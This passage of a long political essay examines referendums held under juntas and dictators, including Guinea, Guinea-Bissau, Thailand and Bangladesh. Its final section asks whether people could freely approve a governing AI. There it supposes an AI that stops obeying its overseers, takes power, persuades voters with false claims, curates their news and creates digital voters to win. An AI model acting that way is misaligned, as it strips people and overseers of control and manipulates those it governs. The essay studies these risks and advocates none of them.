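*The World of Referendums* (Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2026) lists more recent constitutional referendums under military regimes in Mali and Chad in 2023, Gabon in 2024 and Guinea on 21 September 2025. All four ended in a large official yes. If juntas nearly always announce a large yes, whether or not they are popular, that result is weak evidence that a particular junta is popular.

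Guinea's recent history supports this suspicion. In 2020, by the official count, about nine in ten voters approved a constitution that let President Alpha Condé seek a third term. In 2021 Mamady Doumbouya, an army officer, overthrew Condé and promised not to run for president. In 2025, again by the official count, about 89 per cent of voters approved the junta's replacement constitution, which strengthened the presidency and made further revision very difficult. Doumbouya then ran for president and won.

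Labud and colleagues describe severe restrictions on the media and boycotts by opposition groups. Guineans may sincerely have preferred the second constitution, and many were certainly glad to see Condé go. But the official results show roughly nine in ten votes in favor of both Condé's constitution and that of the officers who overthrew him, so the outcome seems to depend more on who is in office than on what they propose.

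### Guinea-Bissau in 2026

In neighbouring Guinea-Bissau, soldiers seized power on 26 November 2025, three days after a general election and before officials had announced the results. President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his main challenger, Fernando Dias, had both claimed victory. The army installed General Horta Inta-a as transitional president for one year and replaced parliament with a National Transitional Council.

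Niang (2026), in *Constitutional Referendum in Guinea-Bissau*, points out that writing a constitution was not part of the council's mandate. The council still had experts it had chosen draft one. The text let the president appoint and dismiss the prime minister, which the council presented as a cure for the recurring conflicts between the two offices. Bubacar Ture, the head of the country's Human Rights League, said that nobody outside had been consulted and that "Everything was produced in secret", according to allAfrica's *Guinea Bissau* (2026). The new constitution forbids amendments for ten years, as allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026) reports, so a future parliament could not quickly undo it.

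On 30 August 2026 voters voted yes or no on the "entry into force" of the constitution the council had approved, and the main opposition parties called for a boycott. RTP's *Guiné-Bissau. "Sim" vence referendo sobre entrada em vigor da nova Constituição* gives the electoral commission's provisional figures. Of 914,428 registered voters, 572,714 took part, or about 63 per cent. There were 383,117 yes votes and 160,904 no votes, or 70 per cent to 30. Even if these figures are accurate, only 42 per cent of registered voters voted yes.

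Jornal Económico's *Guiné-Bissau* (2026) reports that the main opposition coalitions disputed the official account, putting turnout below 10 per cent in every region and complaining that nobody independent had scrutinised the vote. If they were right about turnout, fewer than 92,000 people voted. The official no vote alone is much larger than that, so officials would have had to invent tens of thousands of votes against their own constitution. They might have done so to make the result look believable, but the opposition's estimate had no independent count behind it either.

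Reporters' observations cast doubt on the official turnout without confirming the opposition's figure. Journalists from the news agency AFP visited five polling stations in the capital and saw voters arriving in small numbers, although heavy rain that morning had kept some away (Africanews, *Vote counting underway in Guinea-Bissau referendum that could expand presidential powers*, 2026). The commission reported strong turnout in the eastern regions of Bafatá and Gabú (Africanews, *Guinea-Bissau votes on stronger presidency as military transition nears end*, 2026), but local journalists told AFP that turnout there was mixed or even weak (Boursorama, *Référendum en Guinée-Bissau*, 2026).

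Turnout matters more than the 70 per cent. If almost two-thirds of voters really ignored the boycott, that is some evidence that people wanted the new constitution, or at least wanted a say in it. If very few voted, the percentage of yes votes is almost no evidence of what the country wanted. The only national count came from an electoral commission working under the junta, and Niang records widespread doubts about its independence.

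The junta had presented the constitution as a way to stabilise institutions before general elections on 6 December, which were meant to restore civilian rule. The day after the referendum, the opposition warned that the regime might try to postpone the elections. In October the prime minister said that conditions for a December vote were not in place. On 26 November, the first anniversary of the coup, Inta-a moved the elections to 26 November 2028. ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) quotes him as saying that the country lacked the technical, material and financial conditions for credible elections. The same government had managed a national referendum in the rainy season three months earlier, although an election with candidates is harder to organise. Marches and party rallies remained banned, according to The Rio Times' *Guinea-Bissau Delays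 Elections by Two Years* (2026).

We can't tell from the postponement what people thought in August. One voter, a 76-year-old veteran of the war of independence, told AFP that he truly believed the constitution could bring stability, and there is no reason to doubt him. But someone who voted yes to prepare for elections in December was not agreeing to two more years of military rule.

### The Venice Commission's standards

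The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, set out conditions for a fair vote in its *Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2007), which it revised in 2022. The code does not bind these three countries, but it is a useful list of what can go wrong. It requires:

- a legal basis for the referendum in the constitution, or in a law that conforms to it
- a clear question that does not mislead voters or suggest an answer
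- objective information about the proposal and its effects, early enough for voters to use it
- equal opportunities for supporters and opponents, including balanced coverage in public media
- an impartial body to run the vote, a secret ballot, and observers who can watch the count

Most of these conditions make a large yes less likely when most people oppose the proposal, and so raise the evidence ratio. Opponents who can campaign will win over some voters, and observers can catch officials who add ballots. The requirement of a legal basis is an exception, because an illegal referendum could still measure opinion accurately. A vote after a coup often fails this requirement because the old constitution made no provision for such a vote.

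The code also advises against requiring a minimum turnout, because that treats everyone who stays at home as if they had voted no. This is sensible as a rule for deciding whether a proposal passes, but turnout still matters as evidence of support. A constitution can pass with the votes of 10 per cent of the electorate, but that result wouldn't show that most people endorse it.

### Looking for fraud in the figures

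Researchers can sometimes detect false votes without having seen the count. *Statistical detection of systematic election irregularities* (Klimek et al., 2012) plots each polling station or district by its turnout and the winner's share of the vote. In most honest elections the points form a roughly round cloud, because places differ somewhat in both respects. Ballot stuffing raises both figures. Suppose a station has 1,000 registered voters, of whom 500 vote, 300 of them yes. If officials add 300 yes ballots, turnout rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the yes vote from 60 to 75 per cent. When this happens at many stations, the cloud stretches towards the corner where turnout and the winner's share are both 100 per cent. The paper reports this pattern in then-recent elections in Russia and Uganda.

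The Russian physicist Sergey Shpilkin used a related method on Russia's 2020 vote on constitutional changes that allowed Vladimir Putin to run for president again. The official result was 78 per cent yes on a turnout of 68 per cent. Shpilkin estimated that more than 20 million yes votes were anomalous, but about two-thirds of the remaining votes were still yes. Fraud in the count does not necessarily mean that the government would have lost without it.

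Honest elections can also produce unusual patterns. Canada's results form more than one cluster because Quebec votes so differently from the other provinces. A boycott is a more serious problem because, like ballot stuffing, it can make places with higher turnout also report a higher yes share. Suppose nine in ten supporters of a constitution vote, but only one in five opponents do. A town of 1,000 voters with 800 supporters will report 76 per cent turnout and 95 per cent yes. A town of the same size with 400 supporters will report 48 per cent turnout and 75 per cent yes.

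The method needs results from each polling station, so it cannot test a single national total. It may also miss fraud if a ministry invents local figures carefully enough to look natural. It can detect false ballots but not intimidation, since the harbourmaster's figures will be accurate even if every islander votes yes because the guards are watching.

### Could the support be real?

A government may control a vote it would have won anyway. George Sand thought so in 1852, and Shpilkin's estimate suggests something similar about Russia in 2020. Rulers may do this to win a larger majority, or to deny their opponents a platform even for a month. So a controlled vote gives some reason to suspect that the ruler feared losing a free one, but it doesn't prove it.

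To find out, researchers have to ask in ways that make it safe to answer honestly. For *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), Timothy Frye and colleagues used surveys from early 2015 in which some respondents saw a list of three political figures and said how many they supported, but not which ones. Other respondents saw the same list with Putin added. The difference between the two groups' average answers gave an estimate of Putin's support without anyone having to reveal their opinion of him. The estimate was about 80 per cent, compared with 86 to 88 per cent when interviewers asked directly, so most of his reported popularity seemed genuine.

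When the researchers repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022, the lists put support for Putin 10 to 20 percentage points lower than direct questions did. Their tests on less sensitive subjects showed that the list method itself can produce estimates that are too low. On balance, they thought Putin was probably about as popular as ordinary polls suggested, though even a careful survey leaves some doubt when people have reason to be afraid.

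Independent counts, petitions and later free elections can provide more evidence, as they did in East Germany, Norway and Myanmar, but they cannot show whether a month of open debate before the vote would have changed people's minds.

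## What ratification changes afterwards

A plebiscite can make the ruler who held it harder to remove, even when outsiders learn little from it about what people think. Every officer and opponent hears the announced total, and it may change what they dare to do even if they don't believe it.

### Plebiscites and the survival of dictatorships

More than two-fifths of the autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2008 held at least one referendum. In the first of two studies of such votes, Penadés and Velasco (2022) examined which dictators hold plebiscites and when. Plebiscites were more likely under military rulers and in regimes that allowed some electoral competition, where a dictator's position may be less secure. They were also more likely in homogeneous societies and tended to come early in a regime's life. This early timing suggests that dictators who call plebiscites are not usually preparing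 to give up power, though Pinochet's defeat in 1988 may have encouraged the impression that they are.

In their 2023 study, regimes that had held at least one plebiscite were over 27 per cent less likely to collapse in any given year than regimes that had held none. In a different statistical model of the same data, they lasted more than 46 per cent longer. The gap was widest between a regime's tenth and twentieth years. These estimates allow for differences in income, economic growth, natural resources, type of regime and the use of other elections. Presidential elections, by contrast, were associated with shorter survival.

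Coups became less likely in the first few years after a plebiscite, but the difference disappeared after about a decade. Protests also became rarer for a few years, but this result was weaker and was clear only when the statistical model accounted for other recent elections.

### How a vote keeps opponents apart

Penadés and Velasco explain these results by coordination. Suppose a port has a hundred dockers, and seventy of them want the harbourmaster gone. Each of the seventy would join a strike, but only if he expected at least sixty others to join. At first they all have a fair idea of how the others feel, so a strike is possible. The harbourmaster then holds a vote by show of hands, with his guards in the room, and ninety-five dockers vote yes.

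The show of hands deters a strike even if nobody believes that ninety-five dockers support the harbourmaster. Each opponent has seen men he took for allies raise their hands, and he knows that they saw him raise his. Any of them might be a supporter, or frightened enough to report a man who suggests a strike. Because no opponent can still count on sixty others to join him, they all keep working. The harbourmaster has prevented common knowledge of the opposition without changing anyone's opinion, paying anyone or locking anyone up. Common knowledge exists when people know what others think and also know that the others know it.

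Officers plotting a coup face the same difficulty, and a large official majority also shows them that mayors and policemen still carry out the ruler's orders. The ruler can also word the question to divide them. In 1947 Francisco Franco asked Spaniards to approve a law that made Spain a kingdom, kept him as head of state for life and let him choose the future king. Monarchist generals could tolerate this more easily than a permanent dictatorship. Penadés and Velasco-Monje (2024), in *Authoritarian personalism, institutional constraints, and plebiscitary rule*, found that autocracies used plebiscites most regularly where one man dominated but a legislature or other institutions could still obstruct him. A plebiscite let him bypass those institutions.

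Ratification does not always work. In August 1953 Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, won a referendum on dissolving parliament with more than 99 per cent of the vote, according to the official count. A coup backed by the United States and Britain removed him the same month.

### Why a longer life is not consent

The survival figures class each regime by whether it ever held a plebiscite, which is a weakness because a regime that lasts longer has more years in which to hold one. Suppose that plebiscites have no effect on survival, that half of all dictatorships last two years and half last twenty, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of holding a plebiscite in any year. The regimes that held at least one will still have lasted nearly 17 years on average, and the others only a little over four.

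Real plebiscites tend to come early, which reduces this distortion. The results on coups and protests largely avoid it because they depend on the number of years since the last vote. Strong rulers may also be more willing to hold plebiscites, and this is harder to rule out. A dictator whose army and officials obey him can win a plebiscite by a huge margin, but he would probably have outlasted weaker rulers even without one.

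Even if plebiscites prolong dictatorships, this doesn't show that citizens consented to the regime. A regime could last longer because the vote won people over, or because it stopped opponents from finding one another. Penadés and Velasco give the second explanation, which requires the regime to have opponents who would act if they could.

Chief Justice Cullinan of Lesotho would recognise a government after enough years of reluctant obedience. This approach has a problem if a plebiscite silences opposition for ten years, because a court that followed him would count years of obedience that the plebiscite had produced.

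### Constitutions and elections after coups

A coup leader can also use ratification to give his rule a new legal basis. *Coups and Constitutional Change* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that 42 per cent of successful coups led to a new constitution. Military plotters often had an elected assembly write it, but the texts were mostly similar to those of other autocracies. An earlier version of the study found that the post-coup constitutions differed in containing more paragraphs, without being longer, and in being particularly difficult to amend.

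The difficulty of amendment matters most for later generations. A coup leader may hold power for five years, but voters who were children when he seized it may need a supermajority to undo the constitution he wrote. The constitutions that military governments recently introduced in Guinea and Guinea-Bissau, for example, both restrict revision.

Other coup leaders seek approval through an ordinary election. Grewal and Kureshi (2018), in *How to sell a coup*, point out that a coup leader has to justify both his rule and the way he came to power. In their data on military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014, leaders who had overthrown elected governments were less likely to hold elections, even though one might expect them to need elections most. The exception was where American military aid was at stake.

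They illustrate this with two coups. After Nigeria's army removed an elected president at the end of 1983, its leaders called no election. Egypt's army removed an elected president in 2013, and its commander, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, won a presidential election the following year with an official 97 per cent of the vote. Egypt received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, and American law restricts aid after a coup against an elected government until an elected government returns. If foreign donors are the audience for an election, its result matters less as evidence of citizens' views than for whether the donors will accept it.

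### Does the final vote matter more than the drafting?

Drafters have usually settled a constitution's text before voters see it. *When Talk Trumps Text* (Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi 2015) tested whether public participation at earlier stages does more for democracy than a referendum at the end. It covers 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. New constitutions had a mixed record overall. On the Polity index, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic), democracy increased after 73 of them and fell or stayed the same after 45. On another index, it increased after 51 and fell after 72.

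They divided each process into drafting, debate and ratification, and gave each stage a score from 0 to 2:

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A ruler, his committee or a ruling party writes the text | An assembly writes it, but elites control much of the process | Freely elected drafters, real transparency or organised input from citizens |
| Debate | Closed | Partly open, but elites get what they want | Open, with visible effects on the text |
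| Ratification | By decree | By an elected body or a flawed referendum | By a generally free and fair referendum |

Countries that scored 0 at every stage had an average Polity score of −3.2, while those that scored 2 at every stage averaged +5.3. Once the researchers allowed for wealth, ethnic diversity, foreign aid, region and the earlier level of democracy, each additional point was associated with a Polity score about 1.2 points higher in the first three years and about 1.7 points higher in years four to six. When they tested the stages separately, drafting had a much larger effect than debate or ratification. They concluded that a referendum is unlikely to correct the "original sin" of a constitution that citizens had no part in writing.

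The obvious objection is that countries already on their way to democracy are more likely to let citizens take part. South Africa wrote its 1996 constitution with wide public involvement two years after its first election open to all races, and it would very probably have been much more democratic than under apartheid even with a less open process. Eisenstadt and colleagues reply that most of the countries with open processes had negative Polity scores beforehand. This shows that most were not established democracies, but they could still have been in transition. The main tests also cover only 63 to 78 of the 138 constitutions, because data for the others are missing.

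The accepted manuscript of their article wrongly states that Morocco in 2011 and Myanmar in 2008 held no referendum on their constitutions. Correcting these two cases would hardly change the averages. But the value of votes like Myanmar's is most in dispute, and a researcher has to decide whether to count them as referendums at all.

The political theorist Jon Elster thinks ratification matters more than direct public input into the draft. He argues that few of the public's suggestions survive in a final text, while drafters who know they must win a vote will moderate what they write. If he is right, some of the benefit of a referendum appears during drafting, and researchers who compare the stages will credit it to the drafters.

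Drafting and ratification can be closely connected. In November 1992, about 54 per cent of voters in Seychelles supported a draft constitution whose drafting the ruling party had largely controlled, but it needed 60 per cent. Because the draft failed, the drafters held public hearings and took written submissions for a new one, which about 74 per cent of voters approved in June 1993.

Agreement among rival parties may matter as much as participation by individual citizens. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) examined constitutions adopted under democracy between 1900 and 2015 and found that those based on an inclusive agreement among political forces did more for liberal democracy, particularly in the early years, before the balance between those forces shifted. Eisenstadt's later work, *Being There Is Half the Battle*, also found improvements where many groups were included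 even though few citizens took part, as in Colombia in 1991 and Tunisia in 2014. Tunisia's gains did not last, as President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021 and replaced the constitution in 2022 after a referendum with turnout of only about 30 per cent.

### Consultation as a political tool

Undemocratic governments also consult the public about constitutions. Of the 300 constitutions that came into force between 1974 and 2021, 121 followed some form of public consultation, such as hearings, local meetings or written submissions. Autocracies produced 74 of these 121. In 1977, Soviet citizens discussed a draft constitution at about 1.5 million meetings. One-party states usually consulted only after publishing a draft, so the public could comment on choices the party had already made.

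Autocracies were more likely to consult the public if they justified their rule by results, such as economic growth or security, and if they had well-organised parties. Both patterns make sense if rulers use consultation against rivals within the elite. A leader who can point to thousands of supportive submissions is in a stronger position to bargain with ministers or generals who want a different text. In democracies, established parties seldom consulted the public when they held few seats in the body that approved the constitution, but usually did when they dominated it. Parties new to power consulted often in either situation. The democratic sample has only 84 cases, so these differences are uncertain.

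Eritrea consulted its citizens about its constitution more thoroughly than most democracies do. After independence, about 158,000 people took part in debates before the drafting, and more than 400,000 took part in another round once they could read the text. An assembly ratified the constitution in May 1997, but the government never put it into effect. The participation may have been sincere and the text good, but citizens had no court or legislature that could make President Isaias Afwerki follow it.

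### When referendums restrain governments

The political scientist Matt Qvortrup views referendums in general more favourably. In *The Rise of Referendums* (2017), he argues that they have usually strengthened democracy and have protected the people even when governments tried to use them as a weapon. Many referendums in democracies have been held more because constitutions required them than because populists agitated for them. Populist leaders who pushed for a vote have often been disappointed. In October 2016, for example, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, held a referendum against European refugee quotas. Nearly all valid votes supported him, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

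This fits the findings on dictatorships, because a leader who faces a free press and independent courts can lose a referendum, while dictators almost never do. Qvortrup also noted in 2017 that dictatorships were holding fewer plebiscites, but the series of votes that African juntas have held since 2023 makes that decline look less certain. Whether a referendum restrains a government depends on the surrounding institutions, which can change from one vote to the next in the same country.

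### Thailand from 2016 to 2026

General Prayut Chan-o-cha took power in Thailand in a coup in May 2014 and put a new constitution to voters on 7 August 2016. A law passed that April set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for spreading false, rude or inflammatory statements meant to influence the vote, and the police arrested people for campaigning against the draft. Prayut said he would not resign if the draft failed and would have another written. About 61 per cent voted yes, on a turnout of 59 per cent. Voters also agreed, by a slightly smaller majority, that for the next five years an appointed Senate should help choose the prime minister.

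The text changed after the vote. In January 2017, the junta allowed changes to the sections on royal powers at the request of the new king, Vajiralongkorn. The constitution took effect in April without another vote. Section 279 declared all the junta's existing orders and acts constitutional and lawful, much as Uruguay's draft of 1980 would have done for its generals.

The 2016 vote had lasting effects through the Senate, whose 250 members were chosen by the junta. In 2019 almost all of them voted to keep Prayut as prime minister. In 2023 the reformist Move Forward party won the most seats in the lower house and formed an alliance with a clear majority there, but only 13 senators voted for the party's leader, Pita Limjaroenrat, and he fell short of the total he needed. Senators whose power rested on the 2016 result had blocked the choice of millions of people who had been too young to vote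 that year.

Parliament could not simply replace the constitution, because amending it required the support of a third of the senators. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that voters must also agree to have a new constitution before anyone drafted it, and then approve the text. In September 2025 it ruled that voters could not elect the drafters directly.

On 8 February 2026, the day of a general election, Thais voted on whether they wanted a new constitution. About 60 per cent said yes, nearly twice as many as said no. A similar majority had approved the existing constitution in 2016.

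The 2016 majority may still have been sincere. Some people voted yes because they wanted elections sooner, then changed their minds after they saw the Senate at work, and the electorate had changed in ten years. The 2026 result is still better evidence of what Thais wanted, since both sides could campaign and voters knew that a no would keep the existing constitution. But it only authorised parliament to begin the drafting process. The conservative Bhumjaithai party won the most seats on the same day, and the drafting still had to pass through the Senate and the procedures that the 2017 constitution had created.

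### Bangladesh in 2026

Four days later Bangladesh held a referendum. The government that called it was also unelected, but had come to power through an uprising instead of a coup. In August 2024 mass protests drove out Sheikh Hasina, who had become increasingly authoritarian over fifteen years as prime minister. An interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus negotiated a set of reforms, known as the July Charter, with the political parties. In November 2025 the president ordered the referendum on putting the charter into effect.

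Voters had to give one yes-or-no answer to four proposals, including a neutral caretaker government at elections and a new upper house. About 68 per cent voted yes on 12 February 2026, on a turnout of about 60 per cent. In the general election held the same day, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) won more than two-thirds of the seats with about half the vote. Hasina's party, the Awami League, could not stand.

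Under the president's order, the new members of parliament would also sit as a council to rewrite the constitution. On 17 February, the BNP's members swore the parliamentary oath but refused the council's, arguing that the existing constitution did not provide for such a body. They had also objected to parts of the Charter during the negotiations, and claimed that winning the election entitled them to follow their own version.

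The dispute had practical consequences, especially for the upper house. The referendum proposed to allocate that house's 100 seats in proportion to each party's votes, and to require its approval for constitutional amendments. This would give the BNP about half the seats, so it would need support from others to change the constitution. The BNP wanted to allocate them in proportion to each party's seats in the lower house, which would let it change the constitution alone.

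Each side could claim a mandate from the same voters on the same day. The BNP had the better legal argument, since the president's power to issue the order was doubtful and a single answer to four questions cannot show that most voters wanted proportional seats. But the ballot did mention proportional seats, and the party's leader, Tarique Rahman, had asked people to vote yes, so he could hardly treat the result as meaningless. *Does a referendum mandate mean unlimited authority?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Daily Star, takes a middle position, calling the vote a "structured act of authorisation" but not "a blank cheque". On this reading, the referendum obliged parliament to pursue the reforms described on the ballot, but gave nobody a general power to remake the state.

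Yunus had organised the election but did not stand in it, and he left office when Rahman became prime minister, so the vote did not extend his rule.

### The African ban on coup makers

The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, adopted by the African Union in 2007 and in force since 2012, is meant to make this separation compulsory. Article 25(4) bars anyone who carries out an unconstitutional change of government from taking part in the elections that restore democracy, and from holding a responsible position in the state's political institutions. In 2010 the African Union decided to apply the electoral ban to all its members. The purpose is to stop officers from seizing power, organising an election and then winning it. Officers who know they can't stand also have less reason to stage a coup.

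In the 2020s leaders who had taken power unconstitutionally in Chad, Gabon and Guinea nevertheless followed the same route to the presidency, according to the official results:

| Country | Seizure of power | Vote on a new constitution | Leader's election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad | Mahamat Déby, April 2021 | December 2023, 86% yes | May 2024, 61% |
| Gabon | Brice Oligui Nguema, August 2023 | November 2024, 92% yes | April 2025, 95% |
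| Guinea | Mamady Doumbouya, September 2021 | September 2025, 89% yes | December 2025, 87% |

The African Union never suspended Chad, although its Peace and Security Council had said in 2021 that members of the military government should not stand for election. It did suspend Gabon, but readmitted it in April 2025, within weeks of Oligui Nguema's election victory. It also readmitted Guinea soon after Doumbouya won. The African Union had set the precedent in 2014, when it lifted Egypt's suspension days after Sisi took office.

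The African Union enforces the ban mainly by suspending countries. If it lifts the suspension when an election takes place, whoever wins, the ban has no practical effect on a coup leader who is willing to wait. National bans have proved just as weak. Guinea's 2021 transitional charter barred members of the junta from standing, but in a referendum that Doumbouya had called, voters approved a constitution in 2025 that left out this rule and so allowed him to run.

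One democratic argument against the ban is that it stops people from electing someone they may want. Many Gabonese were glad to be rid of the Bongo family, which had governed for more than half a century, and Oligui Nguema might well have won a fair contest. But when a coup leader runs while controlling the army and the electoral timetable, it is very hard to know whether he would have won fairly. A ban lasting one election would exclude only one candidate, and he could run later without those advantages.

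After Niger's coup in February 2010, voters approved a new constitution that October, and no member of the junta stood in the presidential election that followed. The coup's leader, Salou Djibo, handed power to the winner in April 2011. The constitution also gave the coup makers an amnesty, which may have helped persuade them to leave. Djibo ran for president in 2020, as a retired officer with no control over the election, and won about 3 per cent of the vote.

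## Whether people could freely ratify a governing AI

Salou Djibo left office in Niger before he asked voters to elect him, so they could reject him without losing anything. A governing AI might not be able to step aside so easily, because nobody else might know how to run the hospitals or the power grid. No AI holds final authority over a country's public affairs today, so past cases cannot settle whether people could freely approve one.

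### How an AI could come to govern

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes one way the question could arise. A company, a government or a group of governments is the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The project's governing board decides which values and rules the AI should follow, and settles whatever those rules leave unclear. The AI then helps to build a better AI, which helps to build a better one still, until the project has a superintelligence, far more capable than any human. With that advantage, the project might automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system.

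At that point the project would be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned a coup. It might have broken no law and threatened nobody, like the shipping company that appointed the island's whole council. But the people it governed would never have authorised it.

Forethought describes the scenario as speculative and the note as a work in progress. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much of it happens inside one project. A private company is the least likely to end up governing, because its own government could watch it and take it over by force.

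People still give the orders in this scenario. For the AI to govern, the board would have to leave final decisions to it, perhaps because it makes them faster and better, or the AI would have to stop obeying the board. Suppose one of these has happened, the AI has governed for five years, and it now asks the public whether it should continue.

### The hopeful case

A governing AI could run a much better campaign than any ruler who has held a plebiscite. It could explain the proposal to every voter in her own language, answer her questions for as long as she liked, and give her the best arguments against its own rule. In Thailand's 2016 referendum, voters could hear the case against the draft constitution only from people who risked prison for making it.

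An AI that nobody could overthrow would also have less reason to rig the vote. Lucien Bonaparte's officials inflated the vote of 1800 to make Napoleon look popular, and dictators use large majorities to discourage rival officers. Such an AI would have no rivals to discourage, so its most likely reason for holding an honest vote would be to learn whether people accepted its rule.

A well-aligned AI would reliably act as the people responsible for it intended. If they intended it to obey the voters, it would give up power after the voters rejected it.

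The weakness of this case is that an AI with no need to cheat could also ignore the result. Uruguay's generals accepted defeat in 1980 partly because they governed as a committee, and in Chile another member of the junta conceded before Pinochet did. A single AI in full control would have no such colleagues. Whether it accepted a no vote would depend entirely on whether it was aligned, and with whose intentions. An AI that faithfully served its board would honour a no vote only if the board wanted it to.

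Even a well-aligned AI would face four obstacles to holding a free vote on its own rule: its power to persuade, people's dependence on it, its ability to predict how they will vote, and the need to trust it to run the vote. Researchers have tested only persuasion in experiments, though not on a question like this one, and the case for the other three rests on argument.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with skilled human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for about 15 minutes, with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which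 it was. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The AI systems did better than every group of people:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
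| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, while those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity gave about 7 pence more.

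The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restricted version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

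The figures seem alarming when applied to a plebiscite. Among participants who at first opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI. Suppose 600 of 1,000 voters oppose an AI's rule, and it talks to each of them once. If 48 per cent of the 600 changed sides and nobody else did, the vote would go from 60 per cent against to 69 per cent in favour.

That calculation goes well beyond the evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test how people vote. Their participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger about a policy, with little or nothing at stake. Voters who had lived under an AI for five years would already know a lot about it, and in the experiments the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. The voters would also know that the AI was arguing for its own rule, and might discount what it told them.

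When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's original shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a ruler who chooses the date of a plebiscite needs the effect to last only until the polls close. A governing AI could also talk to people every day for years, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

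Persuasion, though, is part of any free vote. The Federalists won in Massachusetts by persuading enough delegates, and that is not usually held against the result. An AI could also refrain from arguing for itself, or give its opponents an equally capable AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides use such systems, the firms that build them can still tilt the contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A governing AI that supplied its opponents' AI would have the same advantage. And if false claims work about as well as true ones, an AI could win the argument whether or not it deserved to, which would push the evidence ratio of a yes vote towards 1.

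### When the AI's rule produces the approval

Suppose the change of opinion lasts, and the AI's own rule caused it. Philosophers have discussed a smaller version of this problem in writing about paternalism, which *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter 1977) defines as coercive interference with someone mainly for that person's welfare. An AI that took power to protect people from a catastrophe would be acting paternalistically towards a whole population.

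Carter held that consent can justify such interference even when it comes afterwards. According to *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979), a critical reply, her conditions are met if the person agrees beforehand, agrees explicitly afterwards, or is disposed to agree once asked or given a relevant piece of information. Her earlier thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (Carter, 1974), held that consent is not enough if someone obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences, or if it results from a logical error or a lack of relevant information.

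Brainwashing is the clearest case of warping. If a kidnapper brainwashes his victim into approving of the kidnapping, her approval counts for nothing. But approval can be perfectly good even when the act itself helped to produce it. In an example from John Stuart Mill, an officer pulls a man back from an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. If the officer then shows him the rotten planks and he approves, his approval counts even though the rescue helped to cause it.

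Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, explains the difference by how the approval came about. Brainwashing bypasses the victim's reasoning, while the man at the bridge still makes up his own mind. Chwang admits that he has not worked out exactly which causes are acceptable. Many cases under a governing AI would fall between brainwashing and the bridge case. A woman might oppose the AI when it takes power, then come to support it over the next five years because it cures her daughter's illness and ends corruption in her town. Her approval would be like that of the man at the bridge. But if the AI also chose the news she read each evening, and kept choosing whatever made her like it more, she would still have reasons for voting yes, and most of them might be true.

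Carter's exception for missing information helps here, because how the AI influenced the woman's opinion is relevant information. If she would withdraw her support on learning how it had chosen her news, that support doesn't justify its rule. This is a practical test for moderate cases, but it fails for extreme ones, because an AI that had reshaped her preferences thoroughly enough could show her everything it had done, and she would approve of that too.

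For people who remember life before the AI, Chwang would give more weight to the opinion they held before the brainwashing than to the one they held after it. This doesn't help with voters who grew up under the AI, because they never held an earlier opinion. He notes the same difficulty with children, who judge their upbringing by values their parents instilled, and thinks ordinary child-rearing is acceptable but indoctrination is not. However, parents raise their children among neighbours and teachers who were brought up differently. If a single AI taught every child, there might be nobody with a different upbringing for comparison.

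If digital citizens could vote in a plebiscite on a governing AI, the AI might win by creating enough of them. Forethought raises a similar concern about a project that could become a world government. It opposes giving each person one vote in such a project, partly because the number of digital citizens could grow rapidly, which might let whichever country created them fastest seize power.

Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. In an example he takes from Van De Veer, a gang knocks a man out, so he misses a plane that later explodes. The man is glad he missed the flight, but he may still think the gang wronged him and demand compensation. On Chwang's account, the man consents afterwards only if he doesn't mind what the gang did, and so gives up his claim against them. Likewise, someone who votes yes because the AI has cured a disease may be grateful for its rule and still think it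 had no right to take power.

### Dependence

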